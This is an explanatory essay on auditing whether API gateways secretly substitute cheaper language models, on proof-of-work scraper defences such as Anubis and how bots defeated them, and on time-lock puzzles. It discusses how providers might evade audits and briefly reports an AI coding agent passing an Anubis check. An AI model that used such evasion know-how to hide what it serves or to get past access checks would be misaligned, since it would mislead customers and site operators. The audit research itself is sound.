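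Alhazbi and colleagues first trained a classifier on raw packet sizes and arrival times, but it memorised its training data and did badly on new samples. They then computed 36 features from the same data in half-second windows, such as the packet rate, the regularity of the gaps and the correlation between a packet's size and its timing. They fed sequences of 128 overlapping windows, about 13 seconds of traffic, to a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence forwards and backwards, with an attention mechanism that gives more weight to the most informative moments. On new traffic between Qatar and Sweden, the classifier's F1 score was above 0.85 for most of the 16 models. This score combines how often the classifier is right when it names a model with the share of that model's samples it finds. The score was only about 0.6 to 0.7 for Microsoft's Phi models, which have similar designs.

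The second experiment used ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accessed through the companies' own websites. Alhazbi and colleagues trained the classifier on about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model, then tested it under three new conditions. One was a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through an extra computer.

| Test traffic | Weighted F1 score |
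|---|---|
| Collected on a different day | 85% |
| Collected in Sweden after training in Qatar | 74% |
| Sent through a VPN with an exit in Germany | 71% |

Random guessing among ten models would score about 10%, so the traffic clearly contains information about which model produced it. But even the best of these scores is too low to justify accusing a provider of fraud based on one reply.

### The model or the service?

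The ten commercial models came from three companies, each with its own website and servers. A classifier could learn to recognise Anthropic's servers without learning anything about Claude. When the classifier made mistakes, it mostly confused two models from the same company, which we would expect whether it had learned to recognise models or servers.

A better experiment would be to train the classifier on a model at one company and test whether it recognises the same model at another, but Alhazbi and colleagues didn't do this. They recognise that hardware has a large effect and suggest recalibrating the classifier when the hardware changes. A company can do this for its own machines, but a gateway's customer can't tell when the machines have changed.

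In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models on one server to remove differences in hardware. Their classifier identified the right model 95.7% of the time using 168 features of the encrypted traffic, and 66.5% of the time using the timing features alone. Without the timing features, its accuracy was still 95.7%.

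The most useful features described bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. The server sent each piece of text as a separate message, so the size of a burst partly reflected the length of the model's words and its formatting. Much of the traffic fingerprint was therefore an imprecise measure of the text itself. The serving software may also contribute to the fingerprint. The smallest burst in a reply hardly varied for any one model but differed between most models, and Pouryousef and colleagues mention technical records added by the server as a possible cause.

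They conclude that the fingerprint belongs to the whole serving system. Two models built on the same Qwen3-14B base were easy to tell apart, while the pair most often confused was a Phi model and one derived from Llama. The fingerprint also depended on how people used the model. Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, reduced it to as low as 75%.

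Outside the laboratory, the same model can run at very different speeds. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, compared providers of open models using about a million requests for DeepSeek-V3.2. Sending each request to a suitable provider raised the average speed by about 90% over the developer's own service. For several models, the wait for the first token also fell between the first and last weeks of measurement. Some of the researchers work for the company whose routing service supplied the data, so they had an interest in finding that routing helps. But the differences between providers are consistent with smaller experiments. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that server load and the type of Nvidia chip changed the timing of the same model, and *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that response times varied less on a dedicated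 service than on a shared one.

An honest provider changes its timing fingerprint when it buys faster chips or sends text in larger pieces. It may also hide its timing to protect users' privacy. Pouryousef and colleagues could often tell from the encrypted reply which of six kinds of task a user had set. They list padding, batching and random delays as possible protections, each of which slows replies or uses more bandwidth. A customer who treats a change in timing as evidence of fraud might accuse a provider that had just improved its privacy.

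Alhazbi and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider won't disguise its timing, because the delays would make the service worse. This is doubtful for model substitution, since the substitute is usually smaller and faster than the model it replaces, so the provider can add delays and still match the original's speed. Slow output therefore doesn't rule out a small model. A customer could in principle use very fast output to rule out a large model, but would need to know the fastest speed at which anyone could run it. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) estimates a model's size from total response time and extends the method to unfamiliar hardware, but many models could fit the same size estimate.

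### Asking for a random number

Other tests examine the text of a reply rather than its timing. LLMmap, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, sends a service a few carefully chosen prompts and compares the replies with those of known models. According to Alhazbi and colleagues, it identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight exchanges. Bruckner objects that a provider can recognise such distinctive prompts and treat them as a special case.

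Bruckner's own test asks ordinary questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The full test has ten such tasks, including a coin flip and a favourite colour, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for 40 combinations.

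The auditor collects answers from an endpoint it trusts and from the suspect one, then measures how far apart the two sets are. For one question with answer distributions p and q, the distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JSD(p, q) = H(½p + ½q) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H is the entropy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable the answers are. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no answer in common. If the trusted endpoint always answers 42 and the suspect answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half, it is about 0.31. The auditor averages the distances over all the questions and rejects the suspect if the result is too large.

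Bruckner tried this on 165 models for $34.44. With the threshold set so that the two error rates are equal, the test rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With only eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 queries, both rates rise to 10.6%. These error rates are impressive for one-word answers but too high to settle a dispute. If 10 out of 100 endpoints were impostors, the full test would flag about nine of them along with six or seven genuine ones.

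Those error rates come from comparing two halves of the same collection of answers. Comparing answers from different providers is harder. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers offering the same model and found that the answers differed suspiciously in ten. The cut-off was the fifth percentile of differences between distinct models, so the result shows only that these ten pairs differ more than the most similar 5% of distinct models do. Bruckner overstates this by saying that they differ more than two distinct models typically do. Even GPT-4 answered noticeably differently through Microsoft's Azure than through OpenAI. Bruckner acknowledges that an updated model or an approved compressed version could cause such differences without any dishonesty.

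Bruckner also excluded endpoints where the customer can't stop the model from reasoning before it answers, because answers given after reasoning are distributed differently from direct answers. This left out several flagship models, which are expensive and therefore tempting to replace.

Token counts are easier to collect than timing data but turned out to be less useful. Many endpoints report how many tokens they counted in the prompt, and *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether these counts reveal a model's family. Matching counts were good evidence that two endpoints split text into tokens in the same way, but they failed as a test of whether the models were related.

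### Wrong answers that only one model gives

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by asking about facts at the edge of their knowledge. Every good model can give the height of Everest, so that question doesn't help tell them apart. If a fact is too obscure, a model's guess changes each time. Between these extremes are questions to which one model repeatedly gives the same answer, while other models often give a different one. The auditor checks whether the suspect endpoint's answer matches the trusted endpoint's, whether or not that answer is correct.

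1. The auditor asks the trusted endpoint to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, then asks about each one again in different ways and keeps only the questions whose answers stay the same.
2. The auditor puts the surviving questions to the trusted endpoint once more and counts how often it now disagrees with itself. From this count comes p₀, a cautious upper estimate of the normal rate of disagreement.
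3. The auditor puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint. If it disagrees on k out of n answers, the auditor calculates how likely an honest endpoint with a disagreement rate of p₀ would be to disagree at least that often. If the probability is below 5%, the suspect fails.

Suppose p₀ is 15% and the suspect answers 100 questions. An honest endpoint would disagree on at most about 15 of them on average, and 22 or more disagreements would fail the test. In an experiment with four models, the wrong model disagreed on 21% to 56% of the questions, so most substitutes would clearly fail, but the most similar one could pass or fail.

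Across 16 commercial endpoints, the test caught all 155 substitutions by a cheaper or similarly priced model, and it raised no false alarms in 16 honest trials. Sixteen trials are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 16 trials. Another 30 honest trials with altered settings also produced no false alarms, but they covered only five models. When Fang and colleagues audited 28 endpoints on six gateway platforms, seven endpoints failed. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents once the questions were ready.

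### When only one reply in ten is false

A provider doesn't have to replace every reply. If it sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, a customer who sends 20 queries will receive two substituted replies on average, and there is a 12% chance of receiving none at all:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Substituted replies aren't labelled, and a good substitute will often write something that the promised model could have written. If two of 20 replies are substituted and only one substituted reply in four looks odd, the customer will see an average of 0.5 odd replies from the substitute. The promised model also produces an odd reply now and then.

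Partial substitution is particularly hard to detect with tests that compare averages, and Bruckner tested only complete substitution. Suppose the promised model always answers 42 and the substitute always answers 47, the easiest case for Bruckner's test. Replacing one answer in ten moves the distance for that question from 0 to only about 0.05. The typical distance between two batches of answers from the same model was 0.075, so the shift is hard to notice once the auditor averages over many questions.

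More queries make substitution easier to detect. In simulations where the provider replaced 15% of requests, Fang and colleagues detected substitution 95% of the time using two rounds of questions and a modified calculation. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a short pilot audit to predict how many queries are needed and estimates the share of requests that went to another model.

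*API-TAIL* (2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, concentrates on this problem. It works only for open models, because the auditor has to run the promised model on its own computer. For each reply, the auditor works out how surprising every token is to the promised model. A token to which the model gave a probability of p has a surprisal of −log p. The score for a reply with L tokens is

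z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the surprisal the model would expect at that point and σₜ² is its variance. A reply that the promised model could easily have written scores close to zero, while a score above 3 is very unusual.

Honest providers complicate this by choosing different settings. A higher temperature, for example, makes all of a provider's replies a little more surprising. Before counting the unusual replies, API-TAIL therefore finds the single temperature at which the batch's scores add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the shift that all the replies share. Replies from another model still tend to stand out, and the auditor counts those that score above 3. To set the limit, the auditor runs the promised model with 16 to 19 different honest settings and uses the most permissive result.

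The study collected 143,955 responses. On 26 honest endpoints serving either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers also mixed replies from cheaper models into replies from the promised one to measure power, the probability of detecting the substitution. With 200 requests and one reply in ten replaced, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. Two earlier tests, calibrated for the same range of honest settings, detected none of the main substitutes at that replacement rate.

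How well it works depends on the substitute. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 ordinary requests at the provider's default settings:

| Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
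| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The last two rows show the same older model on two platforms. With short replies at fixed settings, API-TAIL detected both versions at similar rates, 0.33 and 0.42, so the developer's default settings seem to have hidden the difference. A text test therefore also partly measures the service. The three combinations below 0.69 all involved this older model, a natural choice for a provider that wants to save money without customers noticing.

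### What no outside test can settle

Some disputes are about what counts as the same model. Providers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run and may make it slightly worse. API-TAIL counts endpoints with 8-bit weights as honest but leaves those with 4-bit weights out of its main false-alarm figures. A customer who expected 16-bit weights might feel cheated by either. No test can resolve this unless the provider and the customer have agreed which versions are acceptable.

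Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new material, raises the same problem and can also erase the traces a test relies on. Bruckner found that a Llama model heavily retrained by Nvidia gave one-word answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any other Llama in the study. A customer who compared it with an ordinary Llama would wrongly conclude that it wasn't based on Llama. Even a routine update can make a genuine model fail the test until the auditor collects new reference answers.

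The provider may also treat audit queries differently, for example by sending suspected tests to the genuine model. Fang and colleagues say their method offers no cryptographic protection against a provider that recognises every question, but they can make recognition harder by generating fresh questions that look like ordinary ones. Bruckner relies on rewording, since there are countless ways to ask for a random number, but left testing whether rewording changes the answers to future work.

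Each of these tests also needs a reference model to compare against. An auditor can download an open model and run it. For a closed model, the only reference is usually the developer's own endpoint, so the test can catch a gateway that substitutes another model but can't show that the developer is serving the model it advertises. If the developer quietly switched to a smaller model everywhere, the trusted and suspect endpoints would still match.

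A provider willing to cooperate can supply better evidence. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a trusted auditor gives each model a secret list of words and a small add-on that makes the model favour those words when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor can later check a summary for those words. This check covers only the summary, because the provider could still get the answer from another model. Zhang and colleagues note that linking the summary to the answer may require hardware attestation.

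### Does timing add anything?

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of evidence to test ten commercial gateways. They asked 55 questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and trained classifiers to recognise each model by its answers and how it set out its reasoning. They also measured how much the response time varied when they repeated a question. Response times should vary more if a gateway switches between models, because some models are slower than others.

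The two kinds of evidence often conflict. The table shows results for GPT-4o from OpenAI's official service and from three of the gateways, whose names Lin and colleagues disguised. Variation is the standard deviation of the response time divided by the average response time, measured on the mathematics questions.

| Service | Replies identified as GPT-4o | Variation in response time |
|---|---|---|
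| Official | 98% | 0.63 |
| Gateway A | 47% | 1.10 |
| Gateway B | 62% | 0.68 |
| Gateway C | 93% | 0.92 |

Gateway A's timing and replies both look suspicious. Gateway B's timing is almost normal, but more than a third of its replies didn't look like GPT-4o. Nearly all of Gateway C's replies did, even though its timing is erratic. A customer who relied on timing would therefore have wrongly trusted B over C. Lin and colleagues treat response time only as a supporting signal, because a busy server or a poor connection can cause the same variation as a change of model.

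Timing is even weaker evidence when a gateway substitutes another model for only some requests. If a gateway with the official service's variation of 0.63 sent one request in ten to a model twice as fast, its variation would rise only to about 0.66. That change would not stand out, because variation ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 among the four gateways where more than 90% of replies looked like GPT-4o.

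Timing is more useful when the provider replays a stored answer instead of running a model. Such an answer comes back almost instantly and never varies. The text alone can't show that an answer was stored, because some models also give the same one-word answer every time they run. Bruckner checked for answers that were both identical and unusually fast. Of 2,040 questions that always got the same answer, 14 also had unusually fast replies, but none was fast enough to suggest a stored answer.

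A customer can also record the rhythm of every reply it receives in normal use at no extra cost, whereas a text test needs extra queries, which the provider might recognise. If the rhythm suddenly changes, it is reasonable to spend 67 cents on an audit of the answers' text, because the change in rhythm alone doesn't show that the model has changed.

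## Can proof-of-work separate people, scrapers and AI agents?

A gateway's customer can afford 67 cents to check a suspicious model, but a website has to check each visitor in a moment and for almost nothing. Many sites now receive huge numbers of requests from scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, often to collect training text for AI models. Some of these sites now use proof-of-work, which comes from a 1992 plan to stop junk email.

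### Looking for zeros

The visitor's computer tries different numbers at the end of the website's challenge until the hash of the combined text begins with k zero bits. Each bit of the hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the search takes about 2ᵏ tries on average (65,536 for k = 16), while the website can check the answer by computing a single hash.

Failed tries bring the computer no closer to an answer, so the chance of needing more than x times the average time is about e⁻ˣ. One visitor in 20 needs at least three times the average. Nobody notices this when the average is a tenth of a second.

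In 1992, Dwork and Naor proposed that anyone sending an email should first do a moderately hard calculation, as evidence that the message was worth reading. Their scheme relied on a central authority with a secret key, which Adam Back's Hashcash (1997) did not need. In Hashcash, the sender searched for a string, called a stamp, that contained the recipient's address and the time and whose hash began with enough zeros. A stamp made for one recipient was therefore useless for another, and the recipient could refuse old or used stamps.

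### Why stamps didn't stop spam

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's PC cost at most a dollar a day to run, and they supposed that the spammer wanted another dollar a day in profit from it. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per message. At that price 2,000 messages would bring in the two dollars, so the puzzle had to stop a machine from sending more than 2,000 a day:

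86,400 seconds / 2,000 messages = 43.2 seconds per message

The average honest machine sent about 60 messages a day, and the limit was 33 times higher. But spammers would buy fast machines, while everyone else would use the ones they had. Even with the fairest puzzles then known, the fastest machines were four times as fast as the slowest, which reduced the margin from 33 times to 8.

Spammers also didn't have to pay for their computers, because they had used viruses to hijack other people's. If they had a million hijacked machines, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate mail meant limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, or one every 346 seconds. The margin fell to about 4, and the average honest machine would have spent nearly six hours a day computing proofs of work.

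The number of messages honest people send varies too much for such margins. Laurie and Clayton examined a day's logs for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Only 1.56% sent more than four times the average. But many people switch on a computer, send a batch of messages and switch it off again, so an hourly version of the stricter limit would have affected 13%. A puzzle easy enough for these people was too easy to stop spammers.

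Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, accepted that a single difficulty level couldn't work and proposed two. Unknown senders and recently caught spammers would do a harder computation for each message than senders with a clean record. Liu simulated this with a filter that recognised 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest messages. On average, a spam message took 349 seconds of computation and an honest one took 52. At 52 seconds each, a machine can send about 1,660 messages a day, about 28 times Laurie and Clayton's average for honest senders.

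That answers the objection on paper, but the simulation assumes a filter that already catches 99% of spam, the top of the range vendors claimed. A mail provider with such a filter has much less need for stamps.

### Anubis

Hashcash never caught on for email. Its best-known descendant is Anubis, a free program that Xe Iaso released in January 2025 after scrapers kept overloading Iaso's server. According to Wikipedia's *Anubis (software)*, its main users are open-source projects and sites that host source code.

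Iaso explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that Anubis sits between the visitor and the website. A new visitor's browser receives a page with a small program that searches for a hash with the required zeros. When the program finds one, Anubis gives the browser a signed token, which the browser sends with every request for the next week.

The visitor solves a puzzle once a week, whereas Hashcash required one for every message. A scraper that keeps its token can copy thousands of pages after solving one puzzle.

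Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, calculated how low that price is. Ormandy assumed that each of the 11,508 people who had starred the project on GitHub stood for one protected website. At the default setting a token takes about 2¹⁶ hashes, and a small server that Google rents out free of charge could compute about 2²¹ per second. A week's tokens for every site would take

11,508 × 2¹⁶ / 2²¹ ≈ 360 seconds

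or six minutes. By Ormandy's reckoning, the bill would not reach one cent a month until several million sites used Anubis.

This calculation assumes that a scraper needs only one token per site. In an online discussion of it, Symbiote, who runs a website, reported more than a million requests from over 500,000 different addresses. NobodyNada pointed out that Anubis ties each token to an address, so a scraper that keeps changing addresses to avoid a site's limits has to keep solving puzzles. If it needs 500,000 tokens, the computing time for one site rises from a thirtieth of a second to 4.3 hours on the same free server. Getting that many tokens for each of the 11,508 sites would take about 300 such servers running for a week, which would be a very small expense for an AI company.

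### What kept the scrapers out

Techaro's *Making sure you're not a bot!*, the notice that Anubis shows to visitors, says that the extra load is negligible for one person but adds up for a mass scraper. Iaso's post gives a better explanation of Anubis's early success. Most scrapers couldn't run the page's program at all, and most of the rest lacked the modern browser features it uses. Anubis lets in a scraper that solves the puzzle because the scraper is by then "functionally a browser".

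On this account, the puzzle mainly tested what software the visitor had, and a scraper's operator only has to add the missing software once. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, gave this as a reason for not adopting Anubis, since he expected scrapers to add the necessary code as soon as it got in their way. In *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, Brucker (2025) was using Anubis "with quite some success" that November but expected scrapers to adapt once enough websites had installed it. A scraper's operator has little reason to write code for a handful of small sites, so Anubis protects each site less as it becomes more popular.

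Anubis kept AI crawlers off Codeberg, a code-hosting service in Berlin, for months. In August 2025, Codeberg announced that the crawlers could now solve the Anubis challenges, according to Pro's *Codeberg*. The site slowed down badly. Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense* adds that some of the bots came from networks operated by Huawei.

The most detailed figures come from git.kernel.org, which publishes the source code of Linux. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) describes what happened after the site's administrators installed Anubis at difficulty 4. (Anubis counts zeros in hexadecimal digits of four bits each, so difficulty 4 means k = 16.) The bots left at once and came back a few months later with solutions, so the administrators raised the difficulty to 5. That worked for a few more months, but by August 2026 the bots were solving difficulty 5 as well.

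The site now gets about 6 million requests a day for more or less random pages of its history. Anubis stops 66% of them, which is a useful result for a free program. Another 33% get through by solving its puzzle. Nobody can say whether the blocked visitors are unable to solve it or just don't think the page is worth the computation.

Ryabitsev estimates that legitimate requests make up about 2% of the site's traffic. If that share holds for these 6 million requests, at least 15 of every 16 requests that get past the puzzle come from scrapers.

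The scrapers may even be paying less than the site. At difficulty 5 a solution takes Ormandy's free server half a second. If each of the 2 million successful requests a day needed its own solution, about 12 such servers could supply them all. Ryabitsev reports that a typical address makes four or five requests before it disappears, so if it solves one puzzle for all of them, three servers would do. Meanwhile 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores do nothing but prepare pages for scrapers. (A scraper that solves the puzzle in a full browser pays several times more.)

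### Who pays when the puzzle gets harder

Each step up in difficulty multiplies the average number of tries by 16. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, roughly estimates that a dedicated program on a fast computer makes 50 million tries per second and a browser half a million. These rates and Ormandy's give the following average times:

| Difficulty | Average tries | Dedicated program | Ormandy's free server | Browser |
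|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.001 s | 0.03 s | 0.13 s |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 0.02 s | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 0.3 s | 8 s | 34 s |

A harder puzzle slows everyone by the same factor, so the dedicated program stays a hundred times faster than the browser at any setting. At difficulty 6, the program finishes in a third of a second, while one in 20 browser users waits more than 90 seconds. Raising the difficulty therefore drives away readers long before it deters a company with a data centre.

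A person also has to wait for each solution, while a scraper's operator can run thousands of proof-of-work searches at once and doesn't care which ones finish late. Zakaria calculates that a million solutions a day, at two seconds each, use up 23 years of human time every year.

As the difficulty rises, people with old or cheap devices struggle first. Ryabitsev writes that at difficulty 5 a phone needs a few seconds and becomes uncomfortably warm. Posting as Ryabitsev-Prime, the same administrator judged that difficulty 6 would leave the site usable only to "extremely patient people". Someone replied that a ThinkPad laptop had once needed over three minutes to get into git.kernel.org. Some people can't get in at any difficulty. Iaso acknowledges, unhappily, that Anubis shuts out text-only browsers and machines too old to update, and Zakaria adds screen readers.

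Laurie and Clayton described the same inequality in 2004. Work that took ten seconds on a fast PC could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a pocket computer of the time.

### Puzzles that need memory

The remedy they mentioned was a puzzle limited by memory, which differs much less between machines than processor speed does. In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, Iaso announced in September 2026 that the next version of Anubis would offer such a puzzle, based on Argon2id, a hash function designed for storing passwords. Each try has to fill a block of memory and read it back. A graphics card can compute thousands of ordinary hashes in parallel, but it doesn't have enough memory to do the same with Argon2id.

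In a test by the password-security company Specops, eight of Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics cards computed Argon2id hardly any faster than a single server processor, according to SC Media's *Argon2id password hashing neutralizes GPU advantage in cracking attempts* (2026). The result supports Iaso's expectation that the new puzzle will defeat solvers written for graphics cards.

It won't help phones much, though. Specops compared expensive hardware with other expensive hardware, and a scraper can rent ordinary server processors as easily as graphics cards. The website also has to run one slow try itself to check each answer, so it can't make the tries very slow. Laurie and Clayton had already allowed for a memory-limited puzzle when they calculated a margin of only 8.

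The new puzzle runs on WebAssembly, a fast way of running programs in a browser. Some people switch WebAssembly off for security, so the puzzle could shut them out as well. In *I hate compilers* (2026), Iaso describes making a slower version for them and calls the trade-off between visitors, administrators and developers an "impossible balance".

### Different prices for different visitors

Anubis now also varies the work it requires, in a way similar to Liu's two levels of work. The configuration in Techaro's *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers* scores each request by how suspicious it looks. A mildly suspicious visitor gets a light check with no puzzle. A moderately suspicious one gets a puzzle of difficulty 2, which takes only 256 tries on average. At that level, the puzzle takes negligible computation and tests only whether the visitor runs the page's program.

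This treats honest visitors much better, but sites now rely mainly on the score, rather than the puzzle, to tell visitors apart. Anubis's developers describe the puzzle in its notice as a "good enough" placeholder until they get better at fingerprinting, which means recognising automated browsers by small technical details, such as how they draw fonts. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) likewise recommends proof-of-work only as an addition to fingerprinting, because a capable bot can run the puzzle in a real browser or have another server solve it. Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode combines the two by looking for suspicious traffic and giving it puzzles to solve.

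AI agents make visitors even harder to sort. While writing a change to Linux, Zakaria asked an AI coding agent to read the mailing-list discussion about it, which was behind Anubis, and the agent got past the check. The agent was fetching one discussion for one developer, and the administrators might have been glad to let it in. But a correct answer shows only that some computer did the work, not whether that computer belonged to the developer, the agent's operator or a scraper copying the whole archive. A puzzle whose steps must run in sequence would stop a scraper from splitting it among many processors, but the scraper could still solve thousands of puzzles at once.

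## What do time-lock puzzles and delay functions guarantee?

A time-lock puzzle takes many steps that must run one after another, so extra processors hardly help to solve it, though they do speed up a hash puzzle. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) proposed these puzzles as a way to send messages into the future. For example, a bidder could seal an offer until an auction had closed, or a diarist could lock a diary for fifty years.

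They first considered locking the message with a key short enough to find by trying every possibility. But processors can share that search, and how long it takes depends on luck. They wanted a task that extra processors can't speed up, just as two women can't complete a pregnancy in four and a half months.

### Ten squarings

The setter of the puzzle multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product n and a number of steps t. The solver has to compute

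2^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without p and q, the fastest known method is to start with 2 and square it t times, keeping only the remainder each time. For n = 77 and t = 10, the ten results are

4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16

so the answer is 16.

The setter knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. By Euler's theorem, the setter can replace the exponent with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is 6 × 10 = 60. The exponent here is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the result is 2⁴ = 16.

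The shortcut saves far more work in a real puzzle. If n has 2,048 bits and t is 80 trillion, the setter needs only about 2,100 squarings, so they can compute the answer at once and use it to hide a message. To hide the number 5 in the small puzzle, the setter publishes 5 + 16 = 21, and the solver subtracts 16 after finishing the squarings.

Anyone can factor 77, and the results above repeat every four squarings, so the small puzzle is easy to cheat. With well-chosen primes of about 300 digits each, nobody knows a practical way to factor n or find a repetition. Rivest and colleagues note that finding (p − 1)(q − 1) from n is provably as hard as factoring n, but a shortcut that needs neither could still exist. *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*, by Boneh, Bünz and Fisch, cites a partial answer by Rotem and Segev, who proved that speeding up repeated squaring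 is equivalent to factoring for methods that use only general rules of arithmetic. The proof doesn't cover methods that exploit the numbers' particular digits.

### LCS35

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science (LCS) celebrated its 35th anniversary by sealing a time capsule. The laboratory would open it when somebody solved a puzzle called LCS35, which Ron Rivest had designed to take another 35 years to solve.

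In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explained how he chose t, the number of squarings needed to solve his puzzle. He estimated that a computer running Java could do 3,000 squarings per second in 1999. He expected computers to get 22% faster every year until 2012 and 7.5% faster every year after that, reaching about 195,000 squarings per second by 2034. He set t at 79,685,186,856,218 (quoted in ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle*, 2019). At the 1999 speed, the puzzle would have taken about 840 years to solve.

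Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved it on 15 April 2019. A group called Cryptophage, led by Simon Peffers, finished on 10 May. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives their running times, from which the average speeds follow:

| Solver | Hardware | Running time | Squarings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrot | Intel Core i7-6700, a consumer processor | 3 years 3 months | about 780,000 |
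| Cryptophage | FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reprogrammed | 2 months | about 15 million |

Fabrot must have started around January 2016, when Rivest's forecast implied about 53,000 squarings per second. Fabrot's processor averaged nearly 15 times that. Some of the difference probably came from software, since he used a fast arithmetic library instead of Java. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Cryptophage also had a new squaring algorithm, designed by Erdinç Öztürk. In the same article, Rivest said that the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but that the resources needed for each squaring had fallen much further than he predicted.

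Rivest described his forecast as within a factor of two, because the puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35. That is generous, since the computation took Fabrot less than a tenth of the planned time and the puzzle lasted 20 years only because he started so late. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner had warned in 1996 that somebody has to keep a computer working on a puzzle to solve it, so it doesn't become solvable on a given date. They thought the method best suited to puzzles that take less than a month.

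They had also argued that the fastest computers available to large intelligence agencies were only a small constant factor faster than consumer computers. In 2019 a small collaboration with an FPGA was already almost 20 times faster than a consumer PC.

Rivest's replacement puzzle, CSAIL2019, appears to be unsolved. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected solving time of at least 15 years and lists no solution. The puzzle requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35, and its modulus n is 3,072 bits long. At Cryptophage's speed, the squarings would take about 150 years, even without allowing for the longer modulus. To finish by December 2026, a solver would have had to average about 300 million squarings per second since May 2019.

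This time, if nobody has solved the puzzle by September 2033, the laboratory's director will open the new time capsule in 2034 anyway.

### Letting a stranger check the answer

Rivest could check Fabrot's answer quickly because he knew the factors of n. Anyone else would have had to repeat the computation. A verifiable delay function (VDF) is a slow sequential computation whose result anyone can check quickly. Boneh and colleagues also require the check to accept exactly one output for each input.

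Delay functions can be used to make a lottery fair. Suppose each participant submits a number, and a calculation on all the numbers picks the winner. If the calculation is quick, the last participant to submit could try many numbers and choose one that wins. If it takes an hour of sequential work and submissions close within a few minutes, that participant can't find out in time which number would win.

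Wesolowski's proof lets people check the result without repeating the work. Suppose the prover starts with a number g, squares it T times modulo n and claims that the result is h.

1. The verifier sends the prover a random prime ℓ.
2. The prover divides 2^T by ℓ, which gives a quotient k and a remainder r, and sends back π = g^k mod n.
3. The verifier calculates r independently and accepts if π^ℓ · g^r and h leave the same remainder modulo n.

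The check works because kℓ + r = 2^T. In the small puzzle, g is 2 and T is 10. If the verifier picks ℓ = 7, then 1,024 = 146 × 7 + 2, so the prover sends 2¹⁴⁶ mod 77 = 53. The verifier computes 53⁷ mod 77 = 4 and multiplies that by 2² to get 16, the claimed answer.

For a billion squarings, the verifier needs about 30 multiplications to find r, plus two short exponentiations. To get a wrong answer accepted, a prover would have to extract an ℓ-th root modulo n, where ℓ is a prime it couldn't predict. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible without the factors of n, but anyone who has the factors can forge a proof.

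In practice, the prover derives the prime from a hash of the claim, so it can publish a proof without waiting for a verifier. Boneh and colleagues show that this version needs a much larger set of possible primes than the live exchange, and that an implementation with too small a set is insecure.

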